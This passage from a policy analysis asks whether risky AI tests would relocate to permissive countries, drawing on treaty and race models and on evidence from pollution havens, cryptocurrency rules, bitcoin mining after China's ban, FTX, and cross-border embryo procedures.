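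Hosts probably don't decide independently. Governments read the same research and copy one another, so they are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that every host recognises the danger and refuses, and a 10% chance that all of them underestimate it, in which case each independently has a 20% chance of permitting the test. Each host's overall chance of permitting it is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 33 does so falls from 49% under full independence to 10%.

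Hosts' decisions can also be negatively correlated. A developer refused by one country may look for another that disagrees with the first, and some governments may specialise in accepting what others reject. If no two hosts ever permitted the same disastrous test, the chance that at least one of 33 hosts would permit it would reach its maximum of 66%. A 2% chance for each host is therefore compatible with an overall chance anywhere from 2%, if all hosts always decide alike, to 66%.

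The combined chance that at least one host permits the test also depends on how much the hosts differ. If all 33 have a 2% chance of permitting it, persuading one to forbid such tests lowers the combined chance only from 49% to 48%. If instead one host has a 34% chance and the other 32 have 1% each, the average is still 2%, but persuading the most permissive host to forbid them lowers the combined chance from 52% to 28%. This assumes the developer does not then try harder elsewhere.

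### Why countries stay outside treaties

A government that sees the danger may still prefer to let others deal with it. No world authority can force a state to join a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better inside than outside. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to show that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that cooperation among all 200 or so countries is possible only when the gains from it are small.

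In Barrett's model, each country that cooperates pays a cost and produces a benefit for every country, including those outside the treaty. With 100 countries, a cost of 10 and a benefit of 4 to each country, a country that cooperates alone loses 6, so none does. A treaty with three members is stable because each receives 12 and pays 10, for a net gain of 2. If one left, the other two would each lose 2 by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would gain nothing.

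A fourth country would not stay in the treaty. It would gain 6 as a member but 12 if it left, because the other three would still find it worthwhile to continue. The treaty therefore stops at three members, although each country would gain 390 if all 100 cooperated.

If the benefit is only 0.1005, all 100 countries can stay in the treaty. Each gains just 0.05, and if one left, the other 99 would lose by continuing. Their threat to abandon the treaty is believable only because they would give up so little.

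Barrett also found that participation is a harder problem than compliance. The worst a member can do by cheating is behave as if it had left, so a treaty that can stop countries from leaving can also stop them from cheating. This matters for AI proposals that concentrate on inspections, because inspectors can catch a member that breaks the rules but can do nothing about a country that never joined.

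The model treats all countries as identical and assumes that outsiders receive the full benefits. A deal is easier to reach when countries differ, because those that gain most can pay others to stay. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to space debris, calls a coalition stable if its total profit exceeds the sum of what each member could get by leaving on its own. A treaty can also penalise outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does through trade restrictions.

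A testing treaty could be harder to sustain than Barrett's model suggests. An outsider would benefit from the members' restraint and could also host the tests they forbid. As more countries joined, fewer hosts would compete for those tests, so the last holdouts could earn more by staying out.

Uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe makes this worse. In Barrett's later work on climate negotiations (described by the Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2012), countries have perverse incentives to pledge too little and do too little when science cannot identify that threshold. Likewise, nobody knows at what level of capability an AI test would become catastrophic.

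### Models of AI races and agreements

In Barrett's model, each country gains from free-riding whatever the others do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. A treaty would then need little enforcement, because its members would want to comply once they trusted each other. Which model fits depends largely on who bears the risk. A government that thinks a test could kill its own citizens has good reason to forbid it even if others do not, while one that expects only a small local risk and a large payment is closer to Barrett's model.

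Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and co-authors have modelled races in which a disaster would harm every competitor. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly affects the chance of winning. Emery-Xu adds in a summary of the paper that the danger grows when the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. An agreement among the leaders could therefore leave much of the risk in place if a country outside it can still cause a disaster.

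Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a trailing state with limited capabilities, or only moderate hostility to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models how a leading country could persuade a trailing one to stay out of the AI race. Cash works poorly because a leader that was far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and the trailing country, expecting this, would refuse the deal. Sharing technology works better because it keeps the trailing country close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. When the prize for winning is large, though, a deal is possible only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. A country with almost no AI industry could not threaten to race, so it has no bargaining power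 in this model, but it could still offer to host other countries' tests.

Trager, Harack and colleagues propose changing the incentives through trade instead. Participating states would refuse AI products from countries that an international body had not certified, and could deny those countries specialised chips. In the relocation condition, the first measure raises L for developers in an uncertified country and the second raises R.

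In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) shows how a gap can matter even if no developer moves. In his model of two countries, the one that trails by six months gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Some domestic safety rules, such as a monthly limit on risk, reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one, because they slow the leader late in the race, when its rival can catch up with very capable systems of its own.

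If both countries pause, each must still be able to detect and respond to a secret advance. Gan finds that this becomes harder as computing power grows, because a country that cheats could reach the frontier faster. In his main example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact durations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities also make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

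The players in these models are countries, or firms that do not relocate. A fuller model would let developers choose a host country, governments compete to attract them, and treaty members respond.

### Predictions that evidence can check

Several of these theories predict that governments will copy one another, so copying alone cannot show which is right. The timing and direction of the changes are more informative.

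- **Relocation condition:** Tests should move soon after a ban or a long delay, especially tests that are cheap to move. Companies that sell mainly in the strict market should move less often, unless that market ignores how they tested.
- **Race to the bottom:** Governments should weaken their rules after a competitor does so or a developer leaves, without new evidence that the tests are safe.
- **Sorting and learning:** Rules should change in response to results, becoming stricter after accidents and looser after safe trials. Some differences between countries should last.
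- **Brussels effect:** Companies should run the large market's safety checks on products they sell elsewhere. Frequent withdrawals or delayed releases in that market would count against it.
- **Barrett's theory:** Treaties with nearly universal membership should either require little of their members or make it costly to stay outside.
- **Weakest-link risk:** If tests that one country refuses regularly reappear in another, the danger grows quickly with the number of hosts. If a refusal in one country usually leads others to refuse, it grows much more slowly.

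## Statistical studies of relocation in polluting industry and cryptocurrency

Nobody has enough data to study statistically whether AI tests move to countries with lighter rules, because only a few companies run the most important tests and they publish little about where they run them. Researchers have much better data on polluting factories and on cryptocurrency, a form of digital money that people can send across borders without a bank. Moving a factory is expensive and moving a cryptocurrency trade costs almost nothing, so the relocation condition predicts that similar rules will displace far more trading than manufacturing. However, the severity of the rule seems to matter at least as much as the cost of moving. Outright bans have displaced a good deal of activity, while milder rules have often displaced too little to measure.

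### Polluting industry

According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules drive dirty industries to countries with weaker rules. Early studies mostly compared places at a single point in time and found little or no effect. Such comparisons can miss an effect because industry also affects the rules. Suppose steelworks settle in a region because it has cheap coal and a good port. The air gets worse and voters demand strict limits. A researcher who compares regions in a single year will find many steelworks where the rules are strict, and may conclude that strict rules do not deter steelworks.

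Later studies dealt with this problem by following the same places and industries for many years, or by isolating rule changes unrelated to local industry. They more often found that polluting activity moves, though usually not by much. The results still depend heavily on research design and on what counts as a move. For example, foreign investment in manufacturing between 2003 and 2018 did not shift consistently towards countries with weaker rules. Companies that faced stricter rules at home did buy more businesses abroad, but these purchases do not show that any production moved.

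Average relocation across all industries can be close to zero even when one industry moves a lot. Some of the dirtiest industries, such as cement and steel, are hard to move because the plants are expensive and the products are heavy. Car battery recycling moves more easily, since trucks can carry old batteries to another country. After the United States cut its limit on lead in the air by 90% in 2008, recyclers sent many more used batteries to Mexico, and people living near the Mexican plants were exposed to the pollution.

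### Cryptocurrency trading

In *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (2021), Feinstein and Werbach tested whether new rules drive traders abroad. According to their summary in The Regulatory Review, *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (2020), they collected dozens of major government actions in six large markets, including new rules, enforcement cases and court decisions. They matched these with records of Bitcoin and Ethereum trades on 56 exchanges, the companies through which most people buy and sell cryptocurrency. If a rule drove traders away, trading on that country's exchanges should have dropped unusually far just after the announcement. In almost every test, they found no change distinguishable from chance.

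*The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) concludes that governments should not treat capital flight as a main concern. It also suggests that, because traders can switch exchanges so cheaply, the result casts doubt on warnings that less mobile businesses will leave.

Their data are too noisy to support that much confidence. For some of the 23 American actions in the sample, the margin of error ranged from a complete stop in US trading to more than a doubling. They acknowledge that a null result permits only limited conclusions, and that "hard bans" in a few countries did affect trading.

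Their method also covers only a short period around each announcement, when traders may not yet have reacted. Dufouleur (2026), in *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect*, instead used the dates when rules took effect. She compiled regulations from 28 countries and compared local Bitcoin prices with the US dollar price from 2013 onwards. The rules had a significant effect in the long term but not the short term. She measured prices, so her results do not show whether anyone moved, but they suggest that a study of a few days or weeks could miss a real effect.

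Auer and Claessens, in *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, found that prices, trading volumes and numbers of users all react substantially to news about regulation. News of general bans and of treatment under securities law had the worst effects. This conflicts with Feinstein and Werbach's finding on total trading volume, but less with their finding on relocation, because traders who give up cryptocurrency altogether have not relocated.

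New EU rules on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar, allow a more direct comparison. The issuer of USDT, the largest stablecoin, did not seek authorisation under the rules, and several exchanges stopped offering it to European users by the end of March 2025. *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (Borri and Shakhnov, 2026) compared four exchanges that had a large European audience with ten more global ones over the 15 days before and after 1 April.

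USDT trading fell by about 20% on the exchanges with many European users, relative to the others. Across all 14 exchanges, however, USDC, its authorised rival, rose only from 17.7% to 18.2% of trading in the two coins. The rule reduced trading on the exchanges it could reach but changed the wider market little. The sample is small, the period is short, and the researchers could not tell whether individual traders switched exchanges. The comparison is also imperfect because Binance, which they counted as global, had removed USDT for European users too.

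China's 2017 ban on cryptocurrency exchanges had a much larger effect than the EU's rule. Borri and Shakhnov point out that only the ban changed the whole market. Cryptocurrency trading against the Korean won, the Japanese yen and the US dollar rose sharply, as did direct trading between individuals in China. Trading can therefore move, at least when a government closes the local exchanges.

Other bans have done less to separate a country from the world market. Seikku and Sifat's *Bitcoin bans & regulatory segmentation in digitally native asset markets* examines bans in 19 countries between 2013 and 2024. It finds no significant difference between liberal and restrictive countries in how closely their markets followed the rest, though China and Russia partly separated theirs.

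Access to banks is probably the main reason most traders stay with regulated exchanges. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, explains that an exchange needs the banking system to turn large amounts of cryptocurrency into dollars or euros. Exchanges in unregulated countries usually cannot get reliable access, so a trader who moves there may struggle to cash out. The exchanges themselves are more mobile than this suggests. Binance, one of the largest, claimed registration in China, Japan, Malta, Malaysia and the Cayman Islands within a few years, apparently in response to new rules.

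### Coin offerings

An initial coin offering raises money for a new venture by selling digital tokens to the public. The issuer can register in almost any country and sell over the internet, so moving costs little. In July 2017, the US securities regulator published a report implying that many of these tokens were securities, which issuers would have to register. That September, China and South Korea banned the offerings.

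Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted offerings in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021. After the American report, Europe gained about 14 offerings a month relative to the other regions. The result held when they left out the main European cryptocurrency centres. They do not claim to have shown that the report caused the increase, and eight regions are very few for a statistical comparison. They located issuers by legal registration where they could, so some of the moves may have involved little more than paperwork.

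In *Ban, Boom, and Echo!*, Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker studied the Chinese and South Korean bans on initial coin offerings, using quarterly data on up to 108 countries. They estimated that the bans raised the number of offerings elsewhere by 83% in the short term. The number of offerings with low expert ratings rose by 133%, while the number with high ratings hardly changed. The total then fell by 21% a quarter, and the number of low-rated offerings by 45%.

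This was not necessarily relocation. Bellavitis and colleagues think entrepreneurs in other countries rushed to raise money before their own governments introduced bans. If they are right, a ban in one country can speed up risky activity abroad even if nobody relocates.

The American report and the Asian bans also came within the same three months, so it is hard in either study to separate their effects. The bans would have reduced offerings in Asia, which makes Europe look better by comparison in the first study. The second study counts every country outside China and South Korea as affected from the same quarter, so it has no unaffected group to show what would have happened without the bans. The timing suggests that the restrictions had an effect, but the estimates of its size are not reliable.

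### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's shared record by guessing the answer to a mathematical puzzle. The winner receives new bitcoins. Mining capacity is usually measured in exahashes per second, and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

China had most of the world's bitcoin mining capacity for years, but its share was falling before the government ordered miners to stop in June 2021. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) used Cambridge University's figures to report that the share fell from about 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021.

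The Bitcoin network's total capacity fell to 57 exahashes per second on 27 June, less than a third of its earlier level, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The drop was larger than China's measured share would explain, partly because daily estimates are noisy. By late December the network had almost fully recovered. Miners cannot distort the total by hiding their locations, because it comes from the network itself.

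Country shares are much less reliable. The Cambridge researchers estimate them from the internet addresses of miners in a few large mining pools, whose members combine their computing power and share the rewards. A miner can use a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. Germany and Ireland together had 5% of reported capacity in January 2022, though the researchers knew of no significant mining in either.

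China's reported share of mining fell to about zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3% in September. It was 21.1% in January 2022, the last month in the Cambridge data. Miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The researchers think that many had never stopped, and had disguised their location until they felt safer. The July and August figures therefore overstate how much mining left China and how much arrived elsewhere.

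Even so, a lot of capacity moved. The American share rose from 21.8% in June 2021 to 35.4% in August and 37.8% in January 2022. Some of this increase would probably have happened without the ban, because American mining was already growing faster than the network. Cheap electricity, available sites and favourable state laws may also have attracted miners, so the figures don't measure the effect of lighter rules alone.

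Kazakhstan became another popular destination, with 18.1% of capacity in August. Power cuts followed, and the government raised taxes on miners and began to close unregistered operations. By January the country's share had fallen to 13.2%. This response fits the learning theory better than a race to the bottom, because the government tightened its rules after seeing the problems of hosting the industry. Russia had abundant energy and was close to China, but its reported capacity fell. The Cambridge researchers suggest that the Russian central bank's campaign for a ban may have discouraged miners.

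LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* cites an estimate by the data provider Hashrate Index that China had 14% of the world's bitcoin mining at the end of October 2025, the third-largest share, more than four years after the ban. This estimate may not be strictly comparable with the Cambridge series. Cheap electricity and a surplus of new data centres in some provinces had drawn miners back.

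Miners moved their machines while most traders stayed where they were, mainly because China banned mining completely, whereas most of the rules that Feinstein and Werbach studied let trading continue. A miner who stayed and obeyed the ban would lose all future income from the machines. Miners also need no local customers and earn the same bitcoins wherever they work. They could pack the machines into containers and restart them wherever there was cheap power.

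The risk of discovery probably determined which miners left. A large mining farm uses so much electricity that officials can find it easily. The miners who stayed tended to run small, scattered sites, often with power from outside the public grid. The ban therefore seems to have led some miners to relocate and others to disobey it at home.

### FTX: a licence abroad and a trial in New York

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed after moving to a permissive jurisdiction, where its new regulator missed a serious problem. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, moved the headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021. The Bahamas had passed a law for cryptocurrency exchanges the year before, and FTX's local company registered under it. Hong Kong was planning to restrict exchanges to serving professional investors. Bankman-Fried praised the clear rules in the Bahamas, but he complained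 about Hong Kong's strict pandemic quarantine too, so regulation was probably only part of his motive.

FTX had secretly let Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing and FTX went bankrupt. The misuse had begun while FTX was still in Hong Kong, so the Bahamian regulator did not create the problem, but it had not discovered it in the 14 months since FTX moved to the Bahamas. Nobody can know whether a stricter regulator would have found it sooner.

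The licence did not protect Bankman-Fried from the United States, where FTX had investors, lenders and customers. The Bahamas arrested him in December 2022 at the American government's request and extradited him to New York that month. A jury there convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The United States could apply its law to his conduct abroad, but it needed Bahamian help to arrest him, and it might not have been able to try him if he had been in a country that refused to cooperate.

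The FTX prosecution also came after customers had lost their money. The company's bankruptcy managers later recovered enough to repay most customers the dollar value of their holdings at the time of the collapse. If an AI test released something dangerous, a court might have no way to reverse the damage. The threat of prison would then help only if it deterred the developer beforehand.

### The travel rule and its gaps

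The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. Most countries have written its recommendations into national law, although they are not legally binding. In 2019 the task force extended its "travel rule" to cryptocurrency. The rule requires an exchange to collect and keep the names and other details of a transfer's sender and recipient, and to pass them to the receiving exchange.

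The rule works properly only if both exchanges follow it. If country A has adopted it and country B has not, an exchange in A must send its customer's details, but the exchange in B may have no system to receive them and no duty to send any back. The exchange in A must then refuse the transfer or manage the risk some other way. The industry calls this the "sunrise issue" because the rule takes effect at different times in different countries. Tom Robinson of the analytics firm Elliptic told The Block that a partial split between "compliant" and "non-compliant" countries had created clear opportunities for regulatory arbitrage.

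FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed a law to apply the travel rule, up from 73% a year earlier. The percentage rose partly because fewer jurisdictions answered the question, and the number with a law rose only from 85 to 91. Jurisdictions reported their own progress, and 58 of the 205 in FATF's worldwide network did not answer the survey.

Of the 91 jurisdictions with a travel rule law, 55 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under it. Formal assessments of all the cryptocurrency standards, which cover more than the travel rule, rate only 52 of 149 jurisdictions as fully or largely compliant. Many of the laws are recent, so enforcement may increase. Until then, a company can find a lenient regulator even in a country that has adopted the rule.

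FATF describes offshore cryptocurrency exchanges that register where supervision is weak and use the savings to offer lower prices. Some tell customers to disguise their location, or pose as ordinary customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges. In response, 39 of 114 jurisdictions with licensing rules require licences from certain foreign companies as well as local ones. This requirement works much like a market-access rule, and governments have enforced it by removing apps from online stores and cutting companies off from local banks.

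One badly supervised company can do great damage. A financial group based in Cambodia laundered at least $4 billion for organised fraudsters and North Korean hackers between August 2021 and January 2025. After another company froze more than $29 million of its stablecoins, the group launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. This was a technical way to avoid the control that did not require moving to another country.

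Customers also avoid rules without moving elsewhere. International standards let exchanges skip identity checks on customers who trade less than $1,000 or €1,000. Nershi examined 150 million trades on 66 exchanges in 12 countries over two months in 2020. She found unusually many trades just below the limit in countries that used it, but not in countries where exchanges had to check everyone. When the British Virgin Islands introduced such a limit, trades just below it became more common there than on unregulated exchanges. The data do not identify the customers, so she could not tell how many were criminals.

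The main source of pressure on governments is publicity. The Task Force publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses in their controls on money laundering, known as the grey and black lists. Banks elsewhere check payments from listed countries more closely, or refuse them, so a listing can hurt the whole economy. Nershi describes how economic pressure and concern for reputation have pushed reluctant governments to adopt the standards. The Task Force also publishes a table showing the progress of jurisdictions with important cryptocurrency markets, which it estimates together have about 97% of the world market. Publicity seems to improve legislation more than enforcement, which is harder for outsiders to check.

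The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, similarly found in an October 2025 review that countries had applied its cryptocurrency recommendations unevenly, which left room for regulatory arbitrage. It also found that rules for stablecoins lagged behind other cryptocurrency rules.

### How far the results apply to AI

Like Bitcoin mining, AI training needs specialised chips and a great deal of electricity but doesn't need customers nearby. If a country banned some kind of AI training outright, the history of Bitcoin mining suggests that part of it would move abroad within months and that some developers would continue secretly at home.

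Frontier training would be harder to move than cryptocurrency mining. Miners can divide their work among thousands of small sites with ordinary internet connections. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of advanced chips with very fast links between them, usually in a few large data centres. A developer cannot move the chips in containers and restart them in any warehouse with cheap power, and few countries have suitable sites to spare. The same requirements make secret training easier to detect. These obstacles are much weaker for tests on a finished model, which may need only a small fraction of the chips. A developer can often rent that many remotely.

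The statistics are also less useful because there are only a handful of frontier developers. The cryptocurrency studies estimate average effects across many traders, issuers or miners, but in frontier AI one company's decision could matter more than any average. But regulators know who these companies are, and most have valuable staff, offices and customers in countries with strong courts, which raises the expected penalty for breaking a home-state rule. A small developer with few assets might behave more like the low-rated coin issuers, who reacted most strongly to the bans.

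Relocation also depends on the kind of rule. Most AI laws in late 2026 require companies to assess and disclose risks, so the studies of cryptocurrency regulation are a better guide to their effects than China's mining ban. Those studies give little reason to expect mass relocation, though their results are too imprecise to rule out relocation on a smaller scale. A ban on automated AI research, which one draft bill in the US Congress might in effect allow, would be closer to the mining ban.

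Relocation would also be much harder to detect in AI testing than in cryptocurrency mining. When miners left China, anyone could see the network's total capacity fall and recover. No public record counts the world's AI tests, so a government that banned a test could not tell in the same way whether developers had stopped running it or moved it abroad.

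## Case histories from gene editing and embryo procedures

Cryptocurrency statistics can measure how much activity moved, but they give little information about why any one person moved it. A few medical cases provide much more detail. In these cases, doctors or companies wanted to try a new procedure on human embryos but were hindered by the rules at home.

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo that doctors then use to start a pregnancy. The resulting child can pass the change on to later generations.

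Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo tests a still unreliable technique on a child who cannot consent. The editing tool may cut the DNA in the wrong place, or change only some of the embryo's cells. Doctors cannot rule out these errors beforehand because they can safely remove only a few cells for checking, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* explains.

### The law on heritable editing

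The main treaty is the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe agreement on human rights in medicine. Article 13 forbids changes to the human genome that would "introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* counted 29 European countries as parties in 2020. According to Johnson and Bowman's *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* (2022), Greece and Spain have ratified the treaty, Britain has not, and Ukraine has signed but not ratified it. The United States, Mexico and China are not parties either.

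No American statute forbids heritable gene editing outright, but nobody can lawfully run a trial of it. A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to try a new medical product on people. Since 2015, Congress has added a provision to the yearly budget law that stops the agency from reviewing applications that involve a heritably modified embryo. The FDA may not acknowledge such an application, and the law treats it as never received.

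This arrangement depends on Congress renewing the provision every year. It also places few limits on laboratory work. Privately funded companies may edit embryos as long as they do not start a pregnancy, as Alexander and Swetlitz (2025) report in *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push*.

Most other countries that have a policy on heritable editing forbid it too. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues published a survey of 106 countries, which the Center for Genetics and Society summarises. The center campaigns against heritable editing, and two of the survey's four authors were on its staff. Of the 106 countries, 96 had policies relevant to editing human embryos or reproductive cells, and 78 of these had policies on using such editing to start a pregnancy. Seventy of the 78 prohibited it outright and five prohibited it with possible exceptions. The other three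 had policies too unclear to classify, and none of the 78 expressly permitted it.

That leaves 28 surveyed countries with no policy on such pregnancies, and the survey left out nearly half of the world's countries. The rules for editing embryos only in the laboratory were much looser. Eleven countries permitted it, 23 prohibited it (four with exceptions), and 56 of the 96 had no policy.

A country with no policy on heritable editing may still restrict it through older laws on medicines, clinics or research. Johnson and Bowman use the term "inherited regulation" for such laws when they cover a new procedure that their drafters never considered. The effect of having no specific policy depends on how the older law works. Spain lists four permitted methods of assisted reproduction, and a doctor who wants to try any other needs a favourable report from a national commission and then approval from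 the health authorities. An unlisted technique is therefore forbidden in Spain until officials approve it, but may be lawful by default in a country without such a list.

### From New York to Guadalajara

The best-documented case of an embryo procedure crossing a border involves mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers, and faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the mother's chromosomes into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. They do not edit genes, but a daughter born this way could pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children. The FDA treats the procedure as covered by the budget provision.

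John Zhang ran a fertility clinic in New York with branches in Mexico. A Jordanian couple came to him after two of their children died of Leigh syndrome, a mitochondrial disease. In New York, his team moved the mother's chromosomes into donor eggs and fertilised five of them. Four grew into embryos that doctors could test, and only one had the normal number of chromosomes. The team froze that embryo and shipped it to the Guadalajara branch, where doctors transferred it to the mother. She returned to New York, where she gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

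When the news broke that September, reporters quoted Zhang as saying that the team had gone to Mexico because "there are no rules" there. Mexico had no law specifically on mitochondrial replacement, but *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, 2017) argued that the procedure was illegal under Article 56 of the country's regulations on health research. Article 56 allows research on assisted fertilisation only to solve sterility problems that doctors cannot solve in another way, and the mother was fertile and wanted to avoid passing on a disease. The paper found that the penalties were mild: a fine of up to about $62,000, closure of the clinic, or up to 36 hours in custody.

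They also found a more serious risk in the law of Jalisco, the state that includes Guadalajara. Its constitution protects human life from fertilisation, so prosecutors could have treated the deliberate destruction of the three abnormal embryos there as homicide.

Both arguments assumed that the team had done all the work in Guadalajara. Zhang's team then revealed in an article that it had handled the eggs in New York, and Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano issued a correction. Zhang was wrong that Mexico had no rules, but Johnson and Bowman report that the two scholars now thought neither the research regulations nor the Jalisco law applied to what his team had done.

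The American authorities had a stronger case. In a letter dated 4 August 2017, the FDA (2017) cited Zhang's own article as evidence that his firm had formed a genetically modified embryo in the United States and exported it. According to the letter, he had asked the agency on 22 April 2016, about two weeks after the birth, for a meeting about a clinical trial. He had since agreed not to create more such embryos in the country, according to Bangor Daily News' *FDA cracks down on company marketing three parent babies* (2017), but BioNews reports that he went on marketing the procedure there. The letter listed violations but specified no penalty, and by early 2022 the FDA had taken no further action.

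Each country hosted only part of the test. Mexican research rules did not apply to the work on the eggs in New York, and the FDA had no authority over the transfer in Guadalajara. An ethics board at the Mexican clinic approved the plan, but no American board reviewed the work in New York. A developer can therefore avoid close supervision even if no country allows the entire test, as long as each permits, or fails to police, the part done there. A US rule covering American doctors abroad could have applied to both parts. AI developers could similarly train a model in one country and test it on the public in another.

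On the relocation condition, Zhang had a lot to gain by moving and little to lose. The American rule amounted to a ban, so he could not have completed the procedure in the United States. Moving was easy because he already had a clinic in Mexico and only had to ship a frozen embryo. The expected penalty was also low, judging by what the FDA did afterwards.

Britain was the only country that expressly allowed mitochondrial replacement at the time, under rules that took effect in October 2015. A British clinic needed a licence, and the regulator also had to approve each treatment. Mexico had no specific law on the procedure, so neither requirement applied there. A developer in a hurry may therefore prefer a country with no rules to one that permits the work under conditions.

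Because the test had little oversight, other doctors learned less from it. Zhang's team planned to follow the boy's health until he was 18, but his parents declined further tests of his mitochondria unless they would benefit him medically. The team reported that he was healthy at seven months and has published little about him since.

Mexican politicians reacted by trying to tighten the law rather than loosening it to attract more clinics. Conservative members of Congress were already proposing strict limits on assisted reproduction and cited the case as a reason to pass them quickly. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, who thought the proposals poorly considered, pointed out that a ban would also hurt Zhang's Mexican clinics.

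### Trials in Greece and Ukraine

A Spanish company, Embryotools, also took mitochondrial replacement abroad, but under closer supervision. It worked with a clinic in Athens to try the technique as a treatment for infertility. According to Johnson and Bowman, the team went abroad because Spain's approval process was demanding, and the team suggested that it would apply in Spain after successful trials elsewhere.

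The Greek regulator for assisted reproduction and a hospital ethics board approved the trial, which had 25 participants. By October 2020 the team had reported six pregnancies and at least five live births. In 2017 Greece's national bioethics commission had advised against such trials, but the regulator had the power to allow them.

The move was regulatory arbitrage, but Greece does not clearly fit the definition of a testing haven, because a regulator approved the trial in advance and could revoke the clinic's licence. Both countries are parties to the Oviedo Convention, but their rules could differ because lawyers disagree about whether the genome protected by Article 13 includes mitochondrial DNA.

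The Spanish team's plan also depended on its home country accepting foreign results. If a regulator will approve a procedure based on a foreign trial that it would not have allowed at home, developers have an extra reason to go abroad first. The EU's rule on animal-tested cosmetics gives companies less reason to test abroad.

Supervision in Ukraine was harder to assess. In January 2017, a clinic in Kyiv that had approval from a professional society announced a birth from mitochondrial replacement. It then joined Zhang's team to sell the treatment for about $8,000 to Ukrainians and $15,000 to foreigners. At least one patient came from Sweden. Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences gave the trial ethical approval only in December 2018, nearly two years after the first birth. The partners' own preliminary data from 2019 showed no benefit for older women, and the partners recommended against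 offering them the treatment for infertility.

Zhang had also worked on an earlier attempt in China, where his team reported in 2003 a pregnancy from a form of mitochondrial replacement, but none of the three fetuses survived. The Chinese health ministry quickly prohibited the technique as an infertility treatment. Zhang's later work in Mexico and Ukraine fits the prediction that a test refused in one country will reappear in another. However, all three cases involve the same doctor, so they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than cases from three unconnected teams would be.

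### He Jiankui and the failure of enforcement in China

The only known births from heritable gene editing came from an experiment in the scientist's own country, not a foreign haven. The scientist, He Jiankui, edited embryos in China for couples in which the father had HIV. He altered *CCR5*, a gene whose protein HIV uses to enter cells, hoping to make the children resistant to infection. In November 2018 the journalist Antonio Regalado revealed the experiment in MIT Technology Review. Twin girls had already been born, and a third child was born later.

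China was outside the Oviedo Convention, but He's work appears to have broken several of China's own guidelines, including the 2003 guidelines on modifying embryos. Johnson and Bowman identify several reasons why these did not stop him. Ministerial guidelines are harder to enforce than a statute. National bodies and local officials shared responsibility for applying them but coordinated poorly. The main sanction was revoking a clinic's licence, but most reports suggest that the clinics and doctors who transferred the embryos did not know that He had edited them.

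A court in Guangdong province convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. The offence concerned medical qualifications rather than embryos, so the prosecution was another example of inherited regulation. International pressure on China also contributed to the prosecution.

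Since March 2021, China's Criminal Law has made it a specific offence to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. This made the penalty much clearer to anyone considering a similar experiment, but it came after the three births. It also does not solve the problem of detection, since a scientist who deceives the clinic can still break the stricter law in secret.

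He Jiankui hid his work instead of moving it to one of the dozens of countries with no policy on heritable editing. Nobody knows whether he considered going abroad. The bitcoin miners who kept working in China after the 2021 ban also hid their work instead of moving it.

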